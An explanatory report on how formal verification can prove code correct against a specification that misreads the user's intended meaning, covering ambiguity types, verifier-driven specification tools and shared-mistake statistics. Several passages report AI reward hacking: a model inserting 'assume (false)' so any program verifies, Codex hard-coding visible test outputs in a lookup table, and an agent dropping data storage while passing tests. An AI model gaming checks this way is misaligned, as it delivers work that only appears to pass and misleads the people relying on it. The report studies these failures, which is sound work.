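# Specification ambiguity in verification: whether verified behaviour matches the user's intended meaning

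## What a verifier checks and what the user meant

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what a written specification requires. A proof covers every input the specification allows, not just the ones somebody thought to test. But somebody has to write the specification, usually from a request in plain language, which often has more than one precise meaning. If the writer picks the wrong one, the proof can succeed even though the program doesn't do what the user meant.

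*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) illustrates this with the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the request could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A programmer can write a specification for either meaning, write a program to fit it, and prove that the program fits. Both proofs would be valid, but neither would show which program the user wanted.

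Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, took this example from HumanEval, a set of small Python tasks for testing code generation, where the programmer wanted [1, 3, 4]. Language models have also misread tasks and produced programs that passed verification. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, asked GPT-4 to write specifications and programs together in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and then read the verified results by hand. With their best prompt, 8 of 114 verified programs solved the wrong problem because GPT-4 had misunderstood the description. Lahiri reported in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) that one of the wrong specifications in their collection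 was for removing duplicates. GPT-4 kept one copy of each repeated number, but the task was to remove every copy. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the error rate is out of date, but any model or human programmer can make the same kind of mistake.

### Intent, requirement, specification and program

The *requirement* is what the user said or wrote, here the sentence about duplicates. The *intent* is the set of behaviours the user would accept if she saw them. The *formal specification* is a statement of required behaviour precise enough for a machine to check a program against it, and the *program* is the code that runs. A *reading* is one precise meaning that the words of the requirement allow. *Formalization* means turning a requirement into a formal specification.

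Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between what a user means and what a program does. A proof covers only part of this gap. It establishes *conformance*, which means that the program meets its formal specification, whatever the user had in mind. A machine can check conformance because the program and the specification are both formal objects. The user's intent is not a formal object, so Lahiri held in 2024 that no algorithm can guarantee that a specification matches it; only the user can judge whether it does.

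Software engineers made a similar distinction long before AI systems wrote code. In a 1984 article, Barry Boehm summarized verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats both questions. His longer definitions, reproduced in course slides from UC Irvine, are less useful here because both rely on written requirements. Verification compares the output of each development phase with the requirements from the previous phase, and validation compares the finished software with the software requirements. The two programs for removing duplicates both comply with the request as written, so validation in this longer sense could pass either. Boehm's short validation question distinguishes them because the answer depends on what the user intended.

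### What the tools do

A specification for a single function usually has two parts. The *precondition* describes the inputs on which the function must work, and the *postcondition* describes how the output must relate to the input. For the reading that drops repeated numbers, a postcondition could be that the result contains exactly the numbers that occur once in the input. This function needs no precondition, since it should work on any list. A function that returns the smallest number in a list needs one, because an empty list has no smallest number.

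Dafny, and Verus for the Rust language, check such specifications with an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. The verifier turns the code and its specification into a formula that means "some input meets the precondition, and the program's output on it breaks the postcondition". If the solver shows that the formula can never be true, the program conforms to the specification. If the formula can be true, the solver may return a counterexample, which is a set of values that makes it true. For the program that keeps one copy and the specification that drops all copies, the list [0, 0] is a counterexample, because the program returns [0] and the specification requires the empty list. Misu and colleagues add that the solver sometimes fails to find a proof that exists, so the programmer has to supply hints, such as a statement that stays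 true on every pass through a loop.

A *model checker* suits systems that keep running, such as a network protocol or a set of processes sharing a file. It takes a model of the system's states and the steps between them, and a property such as "two processes never write to the file at the same time". The checker explores the states the system can reach and, if it finds a violation, prints the run that led to it.

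With a *proof assistant*, a person or an AI system writes out the proof and the software checks each step. The most prominent one in 2026 is Lean, which is used for both mathematics and software. A small piece of code called the kernel does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. This guards against faulty proofs, but not against a theorem that differs from the one its author meant to state. Solvers and model checkers have the same limit, because they also take the specification as given.

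### Faithful, too weak and too strong

A little set notation makes the possible errors precise. For a function that always finishes and returns one output, a behaviour is a pair (x, y) of an input and an output. Let

- I be the set of pairs the user would accept (the intent),
- S be the set of pairs the specification accepts,
- P be the set of pairs (x, p(x)) that the program p actually produces.

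Where the precondition fails, the specification demands nothing, so S contains every pair for which "if the precondition holds of x, then the postcondition holds of (x, y)" is true. I works the same way: for an input that the user has ruled out, any output will do. Conformance is then P ⊆ S, and the user is satisfied when P ⊆ I. The specification is

- *faithful* if S = I,
- *too weak* if S ⊈ I, so that it accepts some behaviour the user would reject,
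- *too strong* if I ⊈ S, so that it rejects some behaviour the user would accept.

If S ⊆ I, then a proof of P ⊆ S also proves P ⊆ I, and the user can rely on the program. If S contains a pair outside I, this inference fails, and a program can satisfy S while doing something the user would reject. If S is too strong but allows nothing outside I, good programs fail to verify, and somebody has to find out why.

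A wrong reading normally makes the specification accept some outputs the user would reject and reject some she would accept. If she wanted [1, 3, 4], the specification that keeps one copy accepts [1, 2, 3, 4] and rejects [1, 3, 4]. A program that returned [1, 3, 4] would then fail verification, which could reveal the mistake. The mistake stays hidden if the program follows the same wrong reading. A wrong reading under which verification still succeeds is an *undetected misreading*.

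Weakness can be hard to see even in a careful specification. Lahiri's postcondition for dropping all repeated numbers requires that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. This settles which reading applies, but it also accepts [1, 1, 3, 4] for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] because it doesn't limit how often a number may appear in the result. Endres and colleagues printed only the first half of that condition, which the empty list satisfies for any input. Their postcondition for the other reading compares the number of distinct values before and after, so a function that returned its input unchanged would pass.

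Unlike a stronger postcondition, a stronger precondition makes the specification as a whole weaker, because the program has to be correct on fewer inputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) works through the task of finding the leftmost position of a number k in a sorted array, or returning −1 if k is absent. A postcondition that accepts any position holding k makes the specification too weak, and one that forbids −1 makes it too strong. If the precondition admits only strictly increasing arrays, the specification is too weak because it doesn't constrain the output for [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], a sorted array that the user expects the program to handle. A program could return nonsense on that array and still verify. Leaving out the condition that the array is sorted makes the specification too strong. A correct binary search then fails to verify, because it gives wrong answers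 on unsorted arrays that nobody meant to give it.

Agarwal and colleagues instead leave invalid inputs out of both relations and test the precondition separately. The convention above, which allows any behaviour outside the precondition, is the one used in *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and it matches what a proof permits a program to do. For systems that keep running, a behaviour is a whole run instead of a pair, and the same inclusions apply.

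The literature has its own words for these errors, "soundness" and "completeness", and unfortunately uses them in opposite senses.

| Work | A "sound" specification | A "complete" specification |
|---|---|---|
| Lahiri | does not reject correct behaviour (not too strong) | rejects incorrect behaviour (not too weak) |
| Agarwal and colleagues | accepts no incorrect behaviour (not too weak) | accepts all correct behaviour (not too strong) |
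| Huang and colleagues | accepts everything the program does | accepts nothing the program does not do |

Huang and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the same way round as Lahiri, but they measure the specification against the program instead of the intent. If a program follows the wrong reading, its specification can be sound and complete in their sense and still be wrong for the user. They acknowledge that their measure does not infer intent that is absent from the code. To avoid confusion between the different uses of "sound" and "complete", the rest of this report describes specifications as "too weak" or "too strong" instead.

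### Four ways to go wrong

Ambiguity is only one reason why S and I can differ. A requirement is *ambiguous* when its words allow several precise readings, as with the duplicates. An unambiguous requirement can still allow several outputs. If the user does not care about order, then [1, 3, 4] and [4, 3, 1] are both right answers, and a faithful specification accepts both. *Requirements Validation*, a San José State University lecture page, defines an unambiguous requirement as one that defines exactly one system. That is stricter than necessary, since many systems can fit one set of acceptable behaviours.

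A requirement is *vague* when it has no sharp boundary. "Merge customer records that are nearly identical" has one meaning but no exact cutoff for "nearly". A formal specification has to set one, say at two differing characters, and the user may have no answer when asked about a pair that differs by three. Part of the intent behind a vague request may not exist until somebody asks, whereas a user who makes an ambiguous request usually knows what she meant.

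*Omission* means that the requirement leaves out something that matters. People who ask for duplicates to be removed usually don't say whether the remaining numbers should keep their order, though many would be annoyed if the order changed. Compression software must give back the original data when it decompresses what it compressed. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a project that proves this property in Lean. The property alone doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a program that copied its input would satisfy it. Lorica also recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests.

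Some systems use rules to fill in what a description omits. *SkillForge* (2026), which generates verified Dafny programs from plain descriptions, has a prompt that tells the model to add the precondition x ≥ 0 if the description "implies" that the number is not negative. A correct guess improves the specification, but if the guess is wrong, the program can do anything on negative numbers and still pass verification.

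A *mistranslation* occurs when the requirement has one clear meaning and the formal version gets it wrong. The search task explicitly asks for the leftmost position, so a specification that accepts any position is an error, and careful comparison with the text would expose it. The distinction from ambiguity matters in practice because rereading the requirement cannot settle an ambiguity. In long documents, the boundary between the two is less clear. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, discuss both problems for mathematical texts that AI systems translate into Lean. They point out that an AI system can change the meaning of an argument until Lean accepts it, so a successful check may give no confidence in the original.

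### Why the problem presses in 2026

For most of the history of formal verification, proofs took so much work that experts spent years on a single system and had plenty of time to think about its specification. That has changed quickly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software kits in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the bugs found but do not think such a run shows whether the code is correct. They argue that now that proofs take much less work, the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the argument holds up regardless. Metz, writing for The New York Times, lists several startups, along with Anthropic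 and OpenAI, that hope to verify the world's software with Lean, and likewise points out that someone must first specify how the software should behave.

Some proofs are now too long for a person to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the aid of Claude, in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times, the organization that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof. People can still read the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it, and any difference between the formal and the intended meaning would lie there.

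Ordinary software gets less scrutiny than a famous theorem. Lahiri observes that AI systems produce code faster than people can review it, and that the code looks right even when it is subtly wrong. These systems now write specifications too, with mixed success. The best of the six models that Agarwal and colleagues tested passed 77.8% of their specification-writing tasks. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) adds that traditional verification pipelines offer few ways to judge whether a specification captures the intended meaning. When different people write the specification and the program, a difference in how they read the requirement may show up as a failed proof. A single AI system that writes the specification, program and proof may read the requirement only once, so the same misreading could enter both the specification and the program without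 making the proof fail.

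## How an ambiguous requirement is given one reading

Whoever turns a requirement into a formal specification has to choose a reading of every ambiguous phrase in it. A specification that permits whatever either reading allows may accept behaviour the user would reject. People often choose a reading without noticing the ambiguity. When software writes the specification, the choice may depend on a language model's tendencies, existing code, the verifier, or a score used to rank candidate specifications.

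### Where readings part

*From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) examines ambiguity in software requirements and legal contracts. Much of it comes from everyday words that look clear, such as "all", "each", "only", "and" used with "or", and pronouns. The table gives two formal versions of each invented requirement, and also covers limits, "if", order in time and unstated defaults. In the formulas, ∀ means "for every", ∃ "there is", → "if … then", ↔ "exactly when", ∧ "and", and ∨ "or". The last column gives a *distinguishing example*, a concrete input, state or run on which the two readings give different verdicts.

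| Source of ambiguity | Requirement | One reading | Another reading | Distinguishing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sense | Return the shortest route r. | ∀s: km(r) ≤ km(s) | ∀s: stops(r) ≤ stops(s) | A direct road of 90 km and a road of 60 km with two stops |
| "All" | All users may store 10 GB. | ∀u: size(u) ≤ 10 | sum of size(u) over all u ≤ 10 | Two users with 6 GB each |
| "Every" | A key must open every door. | ∃k ∀d: opens(k, d) | ∀d ∃k: opens(k, d) | Two doors, each with its own key |
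| "Only" | The system only sends managers summaries. | sends(p, x) ∧ summary(x) → manager(p) | sends(p, x) ∧ manager(p) → summary(x) | A manager receives an alert |
| "And" with "or" | Visitors need a badge and a code or an escort. | (badge ∧ code) ∨ escort | badge ∧ (code ∨ escort) | A visitor with an escort but no badge |
| Limit | The voucher is valid until 5 June. | valid ↔ day ≤ 5 June | valid ↔ day < 5 June | 5 June |
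| "If" | Delivery is free if the order costs at least €50. | cost ≥ 50 → free | cost ≥ 50 ↔ free | Free delivery on a €10 order |
| Order in time | The pump stops after the alarm sounds. | ∀t: alarm(t) → ∃u > t: stop(u) | ∀u: stop(u) → ∃t < u: alarm(t) | The alarm sounds and the pump keeps running |
| Pronoun | If the copy differs from the original, delete it. | differ → deleted(copy) | differ → deleted(original) | The files differ and only the copy disappears |
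| Unstated default | Round the price x to a whole number r. | r = ⌊x + ½⌋ | −½ ≤ r − x ≤ ½, and r is even in a tie | €2.50, which becomes 3 or 2 |

A writer can search a real requirement in the same way by going through it phrase by phrase, writing two formal versions wherever such a word appears, and looking for a distinguishing example. If none exists, the two versions accept the same behaviours and either will do. Unstated defaults are the hardest to find this way because no word in the requirement marks them. In the rounding example, most programming languages have a default, but the defaults differ. Python's built-in function rounds 2.5 to 2 and JavaScript's rounds it to 3, so the choice of language can determine the result without anyone having considered how to round.

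Wrongly choosing → can be worse than wrongly choosing ↔. Any shop that satisfies "cost ≥ 50 ↔ free" also satisfies "cost ≥ 50 → free", but a shop that never charges for delivery satisfies only the version with →. If the writer picks ↔ when the user would have been happy with →, any program that passes still suits her. If the writer picks → when she wanted ↔, a program that gives free delivery on every small order can pass. When there is nobody to ask, the stricter version is safer, though it will reject some good programs.

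That only works when one reading implies the other. Neither pump formula implies the other, and a pump that never stops satisfies the second. The writer can require both formulas, so that every alarm leads to a stop and every stop follows an alarm. The two readings of the voucher requirement cannot be combined this way, because a program cannot both accept and refuse the voucher on 5 June.

### Ambiguity that nobody notices

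Most ambiguous sentences do no harm because people read them the same way. Chantree and colleagues (2006), in *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguities in Natural Language Requirements*, called such ambiguity "innocuous" and ambiguity that readers interpret differently "nocuous". Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011), in *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, applied the same idea to pronouns and built an automated method for finding the harmful cases. In the table, most people would probably guess that "it" means the copy, but a programmer who took "it" to mean the original would destroy the user's data.

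Harmful ambiguity often goes unnoticed because each reader sees only one meaning. Berry and colleagues describe "unconscious disambiguation", in which a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one. Two programmers can then write two halves of a system on different assumptions, each confident that they followed the document. Berry and colleagues also quote Don Gause's list of the five most important sources of requirements failure, which includes unrecognized disambiguation and the lack of a clear problem statement.

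One example is the sentence "I only saw one movie today". By the strict rule for placing "only", the speaker saw the movie but did not hear it, perhaps on a plane without earphones. Most people take it to mean that she saw just one. Two people understand each other if both follow the rule or both ignore it, but the risk of misunderstanding rises when only one of them follows it.

In formal logic, the statement that delivery is "free if the order costs at least €50" does not rule out free delivery on cheaper orders, though a shopkeeper who wrote it almost certainly meant to. A specialist who translates "if" literally can therefore produce a formula that is logically correct but doesn't match what the client meant. Agreement among specialists is weak evidence that a formula captures the intended meaning, because they may all share a reading that the writer did not intend.

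### The model's default

A language model that does not ask about an ambiguous request will usually pick one reading of it. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI coding, describes the model as "effectively forced to guess" what the developer wants. The essay discusses a point made by Michael Truell, who heads the company behind the code editor Cursor, and offers no measurements.

People often say that a model defaults to the most common reading of an ambiguous requirement, but nobody seems to have measured this directly. The claim is plausible because a language model builds its output from likely continuations of the text so far. A proper test would survey how often people intend each reading of a set of ambiguous requirements, then count how often models choose each one over many attempts. GPT-4's mistake with duplicates fits the claim, since most programmers probably mean keeping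 one copy when they ask to remove duplicates, but it is a single case. Even if the claim is true, the most common reading in a model's training text may not be the most common one in a particular hospital or bank.

*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a formalization is wrong for any reason. In the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro translated requirements for robots that work near people into queries for a model checker. Of the resulting queries, 95.8% were grammatically correct, but only 77.8% had the right meaning. With 72 reference queries, that means about 13 would pass a grammar check despite having the wrong meaning. The figures do not separate errors caused by ambiguous requirements from mistranslations of clear ones.

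Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, tested what happens when a circuit's description gets vaguer. Their circuit adds two four-bit numbers using a chain of four one-bit adders, each of which passes its carry to the next. Hardware engineers check circuits with *assertions*, short formal properties that a tool tries to prove of the circuit's code. Given the full description, a language model wrote 20 assertions. Mali and Karfa then prompted a model to rewrite the description in two vaguer versions, blurring details such as the carry and the individual bits without adding functions or contradicting the original.

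The moderately vague version yielded 15 assertions, and the very vague one yielded 8. The set of 8 introduced a new signal and used signal names that do not occur in the circuit. The tool nevertheless proved every assertion in both sets. Its coverage score, roughly the share of the design that the assertions exercise, was 15.91% for the set of 15 and 7.50% for the set of 8. Neither set directly checked how the carry moves from one adder to the next.

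An assertion about a signal that isn't in the circuit can pass because it is *vacuous*, meaning that its condition never arises. Even the full description led to four assertions about a signal called tmp, which the description mentions but the circuit lacks. One of them required the lowest bit of the sum to be the opposite of the correct value whenever tmp was on. A tool can prove this assertion if nothing ever turns tmp on. Vacuous assertions also occur outside toy circuits. Mali and Karfa also ran two published assertion generators on two other designs, and the vacuous share ranged from 39 of 180 assertions to 75 of 224.

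The adder experiment is small, with one circuit and one set of assertions per description. The prompt also removed detail instead of creating two competing readings, so the experiment is better evidence about vagueness and omission than about ambiguity. Still, the model wrote fewer and looser properties when the text was unclear, and all of them passed, so a list of proven assertions would not reveal that the verification had become weaker.

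### Existing code

A program often exists before anyone specifies it, and a model can then base the specification on the code instead of the requirement. Mali and Karfa tried this with a faulty version of their adder. A one-bit adder takes two bits and an incoming carry, and should pass on a carry when at least two of the three are 1. The faulty code passed on a carry only when both input bits were 1, so it lost the carry when the inputs were 1 and 0 and the incoming carry was 1.

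A model wrote 14 assertions from this code, and the tool could prove only 5 of them for a correct adder. An engineer who repaired the circuit but kept the assertions would see checks fail and might blame the repair. Mali and Karfa recommend deriving assertions from the design description and using the code only to match signal names.

Some tools deliberately write specifications that match the code. *SpecGen* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states that its tool describes a program's actual behaviour. This is useful when people already trust the code, for instance to check that a faster rewrite behaves like the original. Like the measure that Huang and colleagues use, such a specification cannot show whether the original did what its users wanted.

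### Keeping whatever the verifier accepts

SpecGen asks a language model for a specification of a Java program, runs a verifier, and sends any error message back to the model, for up to ten rounds. If the specification still fails, SpecGen changes it by swapping ≤ for <, "for every" for "there is", "and" for "or", or plus for minus, or by reversing an "if … then". Whenever the verifier refutes one variant, SpecGen tries another, until the specification passes.

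Several of these changes match rows of the table above. Suppose the user meant the voucher to be valid on 5 June, but the program wrongly refuses it that day. A model might interpret the requirement correctly and write "valid ↔ day ≤ 5 June". The verifier refutes this specification because the program violates it on 5 June, which exposes the bug. But SpecGen may then change ≤ to <, and the verifier accepts the result. The final specification matches the program and no longer reveals the bug. Limits are especially vulnerable to this because SpecGen favours variants with few changes and gives changed comparisons the smallest penalty.

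Ma and colleagues count a specification as correct if it passes the verifier, and by that measure SpecGen succeeded on 279 of 385 programs. They also had 15 doctoral students rate how well the specifications described the programs, so the human check, like the verifier, measured fidelity to the code. Both checks are consistent with the stated aim, but the specifications can mislead anyone who takes them as a record of what the programs were meant to do.

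*Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models using Static Analysis* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoSpec, a tool for C programs that follows a similar rule but works toward proving a property that the user supplies. A language model proposes conditions for each function and loop, starting with the innermost. AutoSpec deletes the conditions that the program doesn't satisfy, writes the others into the code as comments, and asks for more. It stops when the verifier can prove the user's property, or after five rounds. It succeeded on 199 of 251 programs.

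The user's property provides a standard independent of the code, but it covers only what the user stated. In Wen and colleagues' example, a program sorts an array, and the property is that no element is larger than the next. A program that overwrote the array with zeros would also satisfy this property. AutoSpec can also remove every condition that the proof doesn't need. If the model had proposed that the sorted array must contain the original elements, this step could delete that condition, because the user's property can be proved without it.

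Tools with this rule remained in use in 2026. *AutoACSL* (2026), also for C, has a model refine its specifications until they verify, and reports complete proofs for 96% of 604 programs when paired with Gemini 3. In hardware, Mali and Karfa compared three assertion generators on a serial-port design. SANGAM, which revises its assertions using the proof tool's output, got 107 of 276 proven. The two generators without such a loop got 29 of 249 and 27 of 253 proven. The loop helps assertions pass, but these counts don't measure whether the revisions brought the assertions closer to the written description or to the circuit.

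Filtering specifications with the verifier removes a model's misreadings if the code is right. If the code follows the wrong reading, the filter instead removes the correct specification and keeps the one that matches the mistake. The verifier's output is the same in both cases, so anyone relying on the filter first needs an independent reason to trust the code.

### Rewards for passing

A system may also generate many candidates and keep, or learn from, those that score best. If it writes both the specification and the program, a weaker reading of the requirement makes a high score easier to get. A program that always delivers free of charge satisfies the looser reading of "if", and a pump that never stops satisfies one reading of "after". This suggests that selecting candidates that pass would favour weaker readings. Nobody seems to have measured this tendency for ambiguous requirements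 in particular, but there is good evidence that systems drift towards specifications that are easy to satisfy.

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) describes a system that translates verified programs, including their specifications, from Dafny into Verus. Successful translations become examples for the language model in later rounds, so its output shifts towards whatever passed before, although its weights stay the same. In a trial on 100 programs without any filter for meaning, the model once wrote "assume (false)", a debugging statement that makes any program verify. That translation was added to the examples, and soon the model was using the statement in all its programs. When Aggarwal and colleagues blocked it, other loopholes appeared, including trivial specifications and translated specifications with small gaps.

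AlphaVerus filters translations in three ways. Simple text rules reject known tricks such as "assume (false)" and trivial preconditions. A language model compares each translation with its source and votes several times on whether the intent matches. Finally, an *exploit model* receives only the specification and makes 32 attempts to find a lazy program that meets it, such as one that always returns an empty array. If any attempt verifies, AlphaVerus discards the translation, because the specification must have left something out. A common gap is a missing condition on the length of the result. The project collected 579 pairs of a specification and a program that exploits it.

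This search would catch some of the weak specifications described earlier, such as the one for removing duplicates that accepts an unchanged list, but it cannot catch a strict specification based on a wrong reading of the requirement. One of the test specifications in *AlphaVerus* is for removing duplicates from a sorted list. The result must be strictly increasing and contain every number in the input and no others. Only one output qualifies for each sorted list, so a program must remove the duplicates to meet the specification. But a user who wanted repeated numbers removed entirely would still get the wrong program.

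In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the same drift when tests replaced a formal specification. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task came with a written description and visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. A hidden set of tests combined the same features without adding requirements. The difference between the two pass rates measures how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

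On one task, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, recorded their outputs, and stored them in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its program recognized each visible test and produced code that printed the recorded output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around Codex kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

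Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features failed to work together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that its joining code had added. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking". That label is too broad, because it covers cases like this one, where the agent may have lacked the skill to do better. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model eliminated the gap.

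Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap on the database task from 35 percentage points to 9, but widened the gap on the compiler task by 25 points. Trying to prove the compiler correct for every possible C program would have exposed the lookup table at once, because the table holds answers only for the visible tests.

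## What a proof can reveal about a wrong reading

A proof attempt would expose the compiler's lookup table because the table conflicts with the specification on every program outside the visible tests. Verification can also expose a misread requirement, but only where the program conflicts with the specification. The verifier checks only whether P ⊆ S, so its result doesn't depend on what the user meant.

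The result can still be evidence about what the user meant, because somebody derived the program, the specification or both from the user's request. Its strength as evidence depends on how likely the program and the specification are to contain the same mistake.

### Passes and failures

| Situation | Does verification pass? | What the result tells you |
|---|---|---|
| Program and specification share a wrong reading | Yes | Nothing about the misreading |
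| Only the specification has the wrong reading | Usually not | The two differ, but not which one is wrong |
| Only the program has the wrong reading | Usually not | The two differ, but not which one is wrong |
| The specification is too weak | Yes, even for some wrong programs | The program does the little that the specification demands |
| The specification is too strong | Not for some good programs | The failure looks the same as a bug in the program |
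| The precondition is impossible | Yes, for every program | Nothing |

When only the code or only the specification has the wrong reading, the counterexample doesn't show which one is wrong. With the two readings of "remove duplicates", the verifier may return the list [0, 0] in either case. The two readings give different results for that list, so somebody can ask the user what the result should be. A programmer who instead edits the code or the specification until the proof succeeds may change the one that was correct.

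A program can pass verification even when it and its specification reflect different readings of a requirement. For example, the shop that offers free delivery on orders of at least €50 might have a program that gives it on exactly those orders, while the specification uses the looser "if", which also allows free delivery on smaller orders. The program still passes because it does nothing that the specification forbids.

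*Modular Verification for Computer Security* (Appel, 2016) gives the example of a function that should return the smallest number in an array, with a weak specification that requires only that the result is no greater than any element. A program could return −1000 for [3, 5] and still satisfy it. A stronger specification adds that the result must be one of the elements. The correct program satisfies both, so verifying it doesn't reveal which specification the writer used. CloverBench, a collection of small test programs for verification tools, includes defective specifications that all verify.

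If this specification also requires the array's length to be greater than 0 and less than 1, no array qualifies. Every program then verifies, including one that does nothing. A vacuity check can catch this mistake.

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* notes that when one system generates the specification, the program and the proof, it is often unclear whether a failure means the specification is wrong, the program is wrong, or the prover simply couldn't find a proof.

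### How often both sides make the same mistake

An invented example shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose a requirement has two readings, and no program can satisfy both. Whoever interprets the requirement picks the wrong reading with probability q = 0.2. For simplicity, assume there are no other bugs and the prover always finds a proof if one exists.

If the program and the specification come from a single interpretation, both are wrong with probability 0.2, and verification passes every time. If two people interpret the requirement independently, the probability that both are wrong is q² = 0.04. Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let r be the correlation between the two mistakes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The probability of an undetected misreading is then

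q² + r × q(1 − q) = 0.04 + 0.16r.

| Correlation r | Both wrong, verification passes | Verification fails | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

If the two people's mistakes are perfectly correlated (r = 1), a pass leaves the risk of a misreading at 20%, the same as before verification. Lower correlation makes a pass more informative but also causes more failures, and somebody has to resolve each one. Independent mistakes are less dangerous when there are more than two readings, because two people can both be wrong in different ways, and the proof will then usually fail. With two wrong readings of probability 0.1 each, the chance that both people pick the same wrong one is 0.02.

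Using separate authors doesn't guarantee a low r. The best-known evidence comes from *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program and the versions' majority vote decides the output. The method works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do, using 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students at two universities wrote the versions from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other.

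Each of the 27 versions had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million more and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed on the same test 1,255 times. Their published statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed.

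About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot 180. Programs from one university also shared failures with programs from the other, so these failures weren't just the product of one department's teaching. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove unusual mistakes more readily than common ones.

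Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently at the very high reliability life-critical software needs.

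Knight and Leveson's experiment is only indirect evidence about misreadings. An earlier project had found ambiguities in the same specification, so they carefully revised it before the experiment, and they believed that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity. Still, people working separately made the same mistakes even with the revised text. If most readers misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way, they would share that mistake too.

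Writing a specification in several formal languages doesn't help much if the interpretation comes from the same source. Knight and Leveson mention an experiment by Kelly and Avizienis that used specifications in three languages, all written by one person, and describe the specifications' independence as "syntactic only". This matters again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes. If one model writes ten programs and the specification, they may all follow the model's default reading.

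### When a model sees both the requirement and the code

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how well language models specify programs that may be wrong. They gave each model a requirement and a C program, and asked for a specification without revealing whether the program was correct. The programs were 500 correct and 903 incorrect human solutions to 500 programming-contest problems. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote specifications in ACSL, a specification language for C, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove that the programs met them. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the results may understate what the models can do.

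Most attempts failed even for correct programs. Across the three models, Frama-C proved 277 of 1,500 programs correct when the model was given both the requirement and the code, and 341 when it was given only the code. One problem shows why. The task is to count the cells in a diamond that grows by one layer at each step, and the program uses the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given the requirement as well as the code, GPT-5.5 defined the number layer by layer, and Frama-C couldn't prove that the definition agreed with the formula. This failure was not evidence of a bug. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the specification, and Frama-C proved the program correct immediately. Because that proof only compared the formula with itself, it was not evidence that the formula counts the cells correctly.

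If a program is incorrect, verifying it against a faithful specification should fail. To find out which specifications were faithful, Wang and colleagues turned them into run-time checks and ran each program on up to 40 contest tests. By this measure, only about a quarter of the incorrect programs got a faithful specification: 235 of 903 with GPT-5.5, 222 with GPT-5.4-mini and 219 with DeepSeek-v4-pro.

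These figures are rough. A specification could count as faithful even if it accepted over half of the program's wrong answers, and the rule didn't penalize it for rejecting right ones. But the method couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, many of them complex, and some of those may have been faithful. When people labelled 150 specifications by hand, their labels agreed only moderately with the automatic ones.

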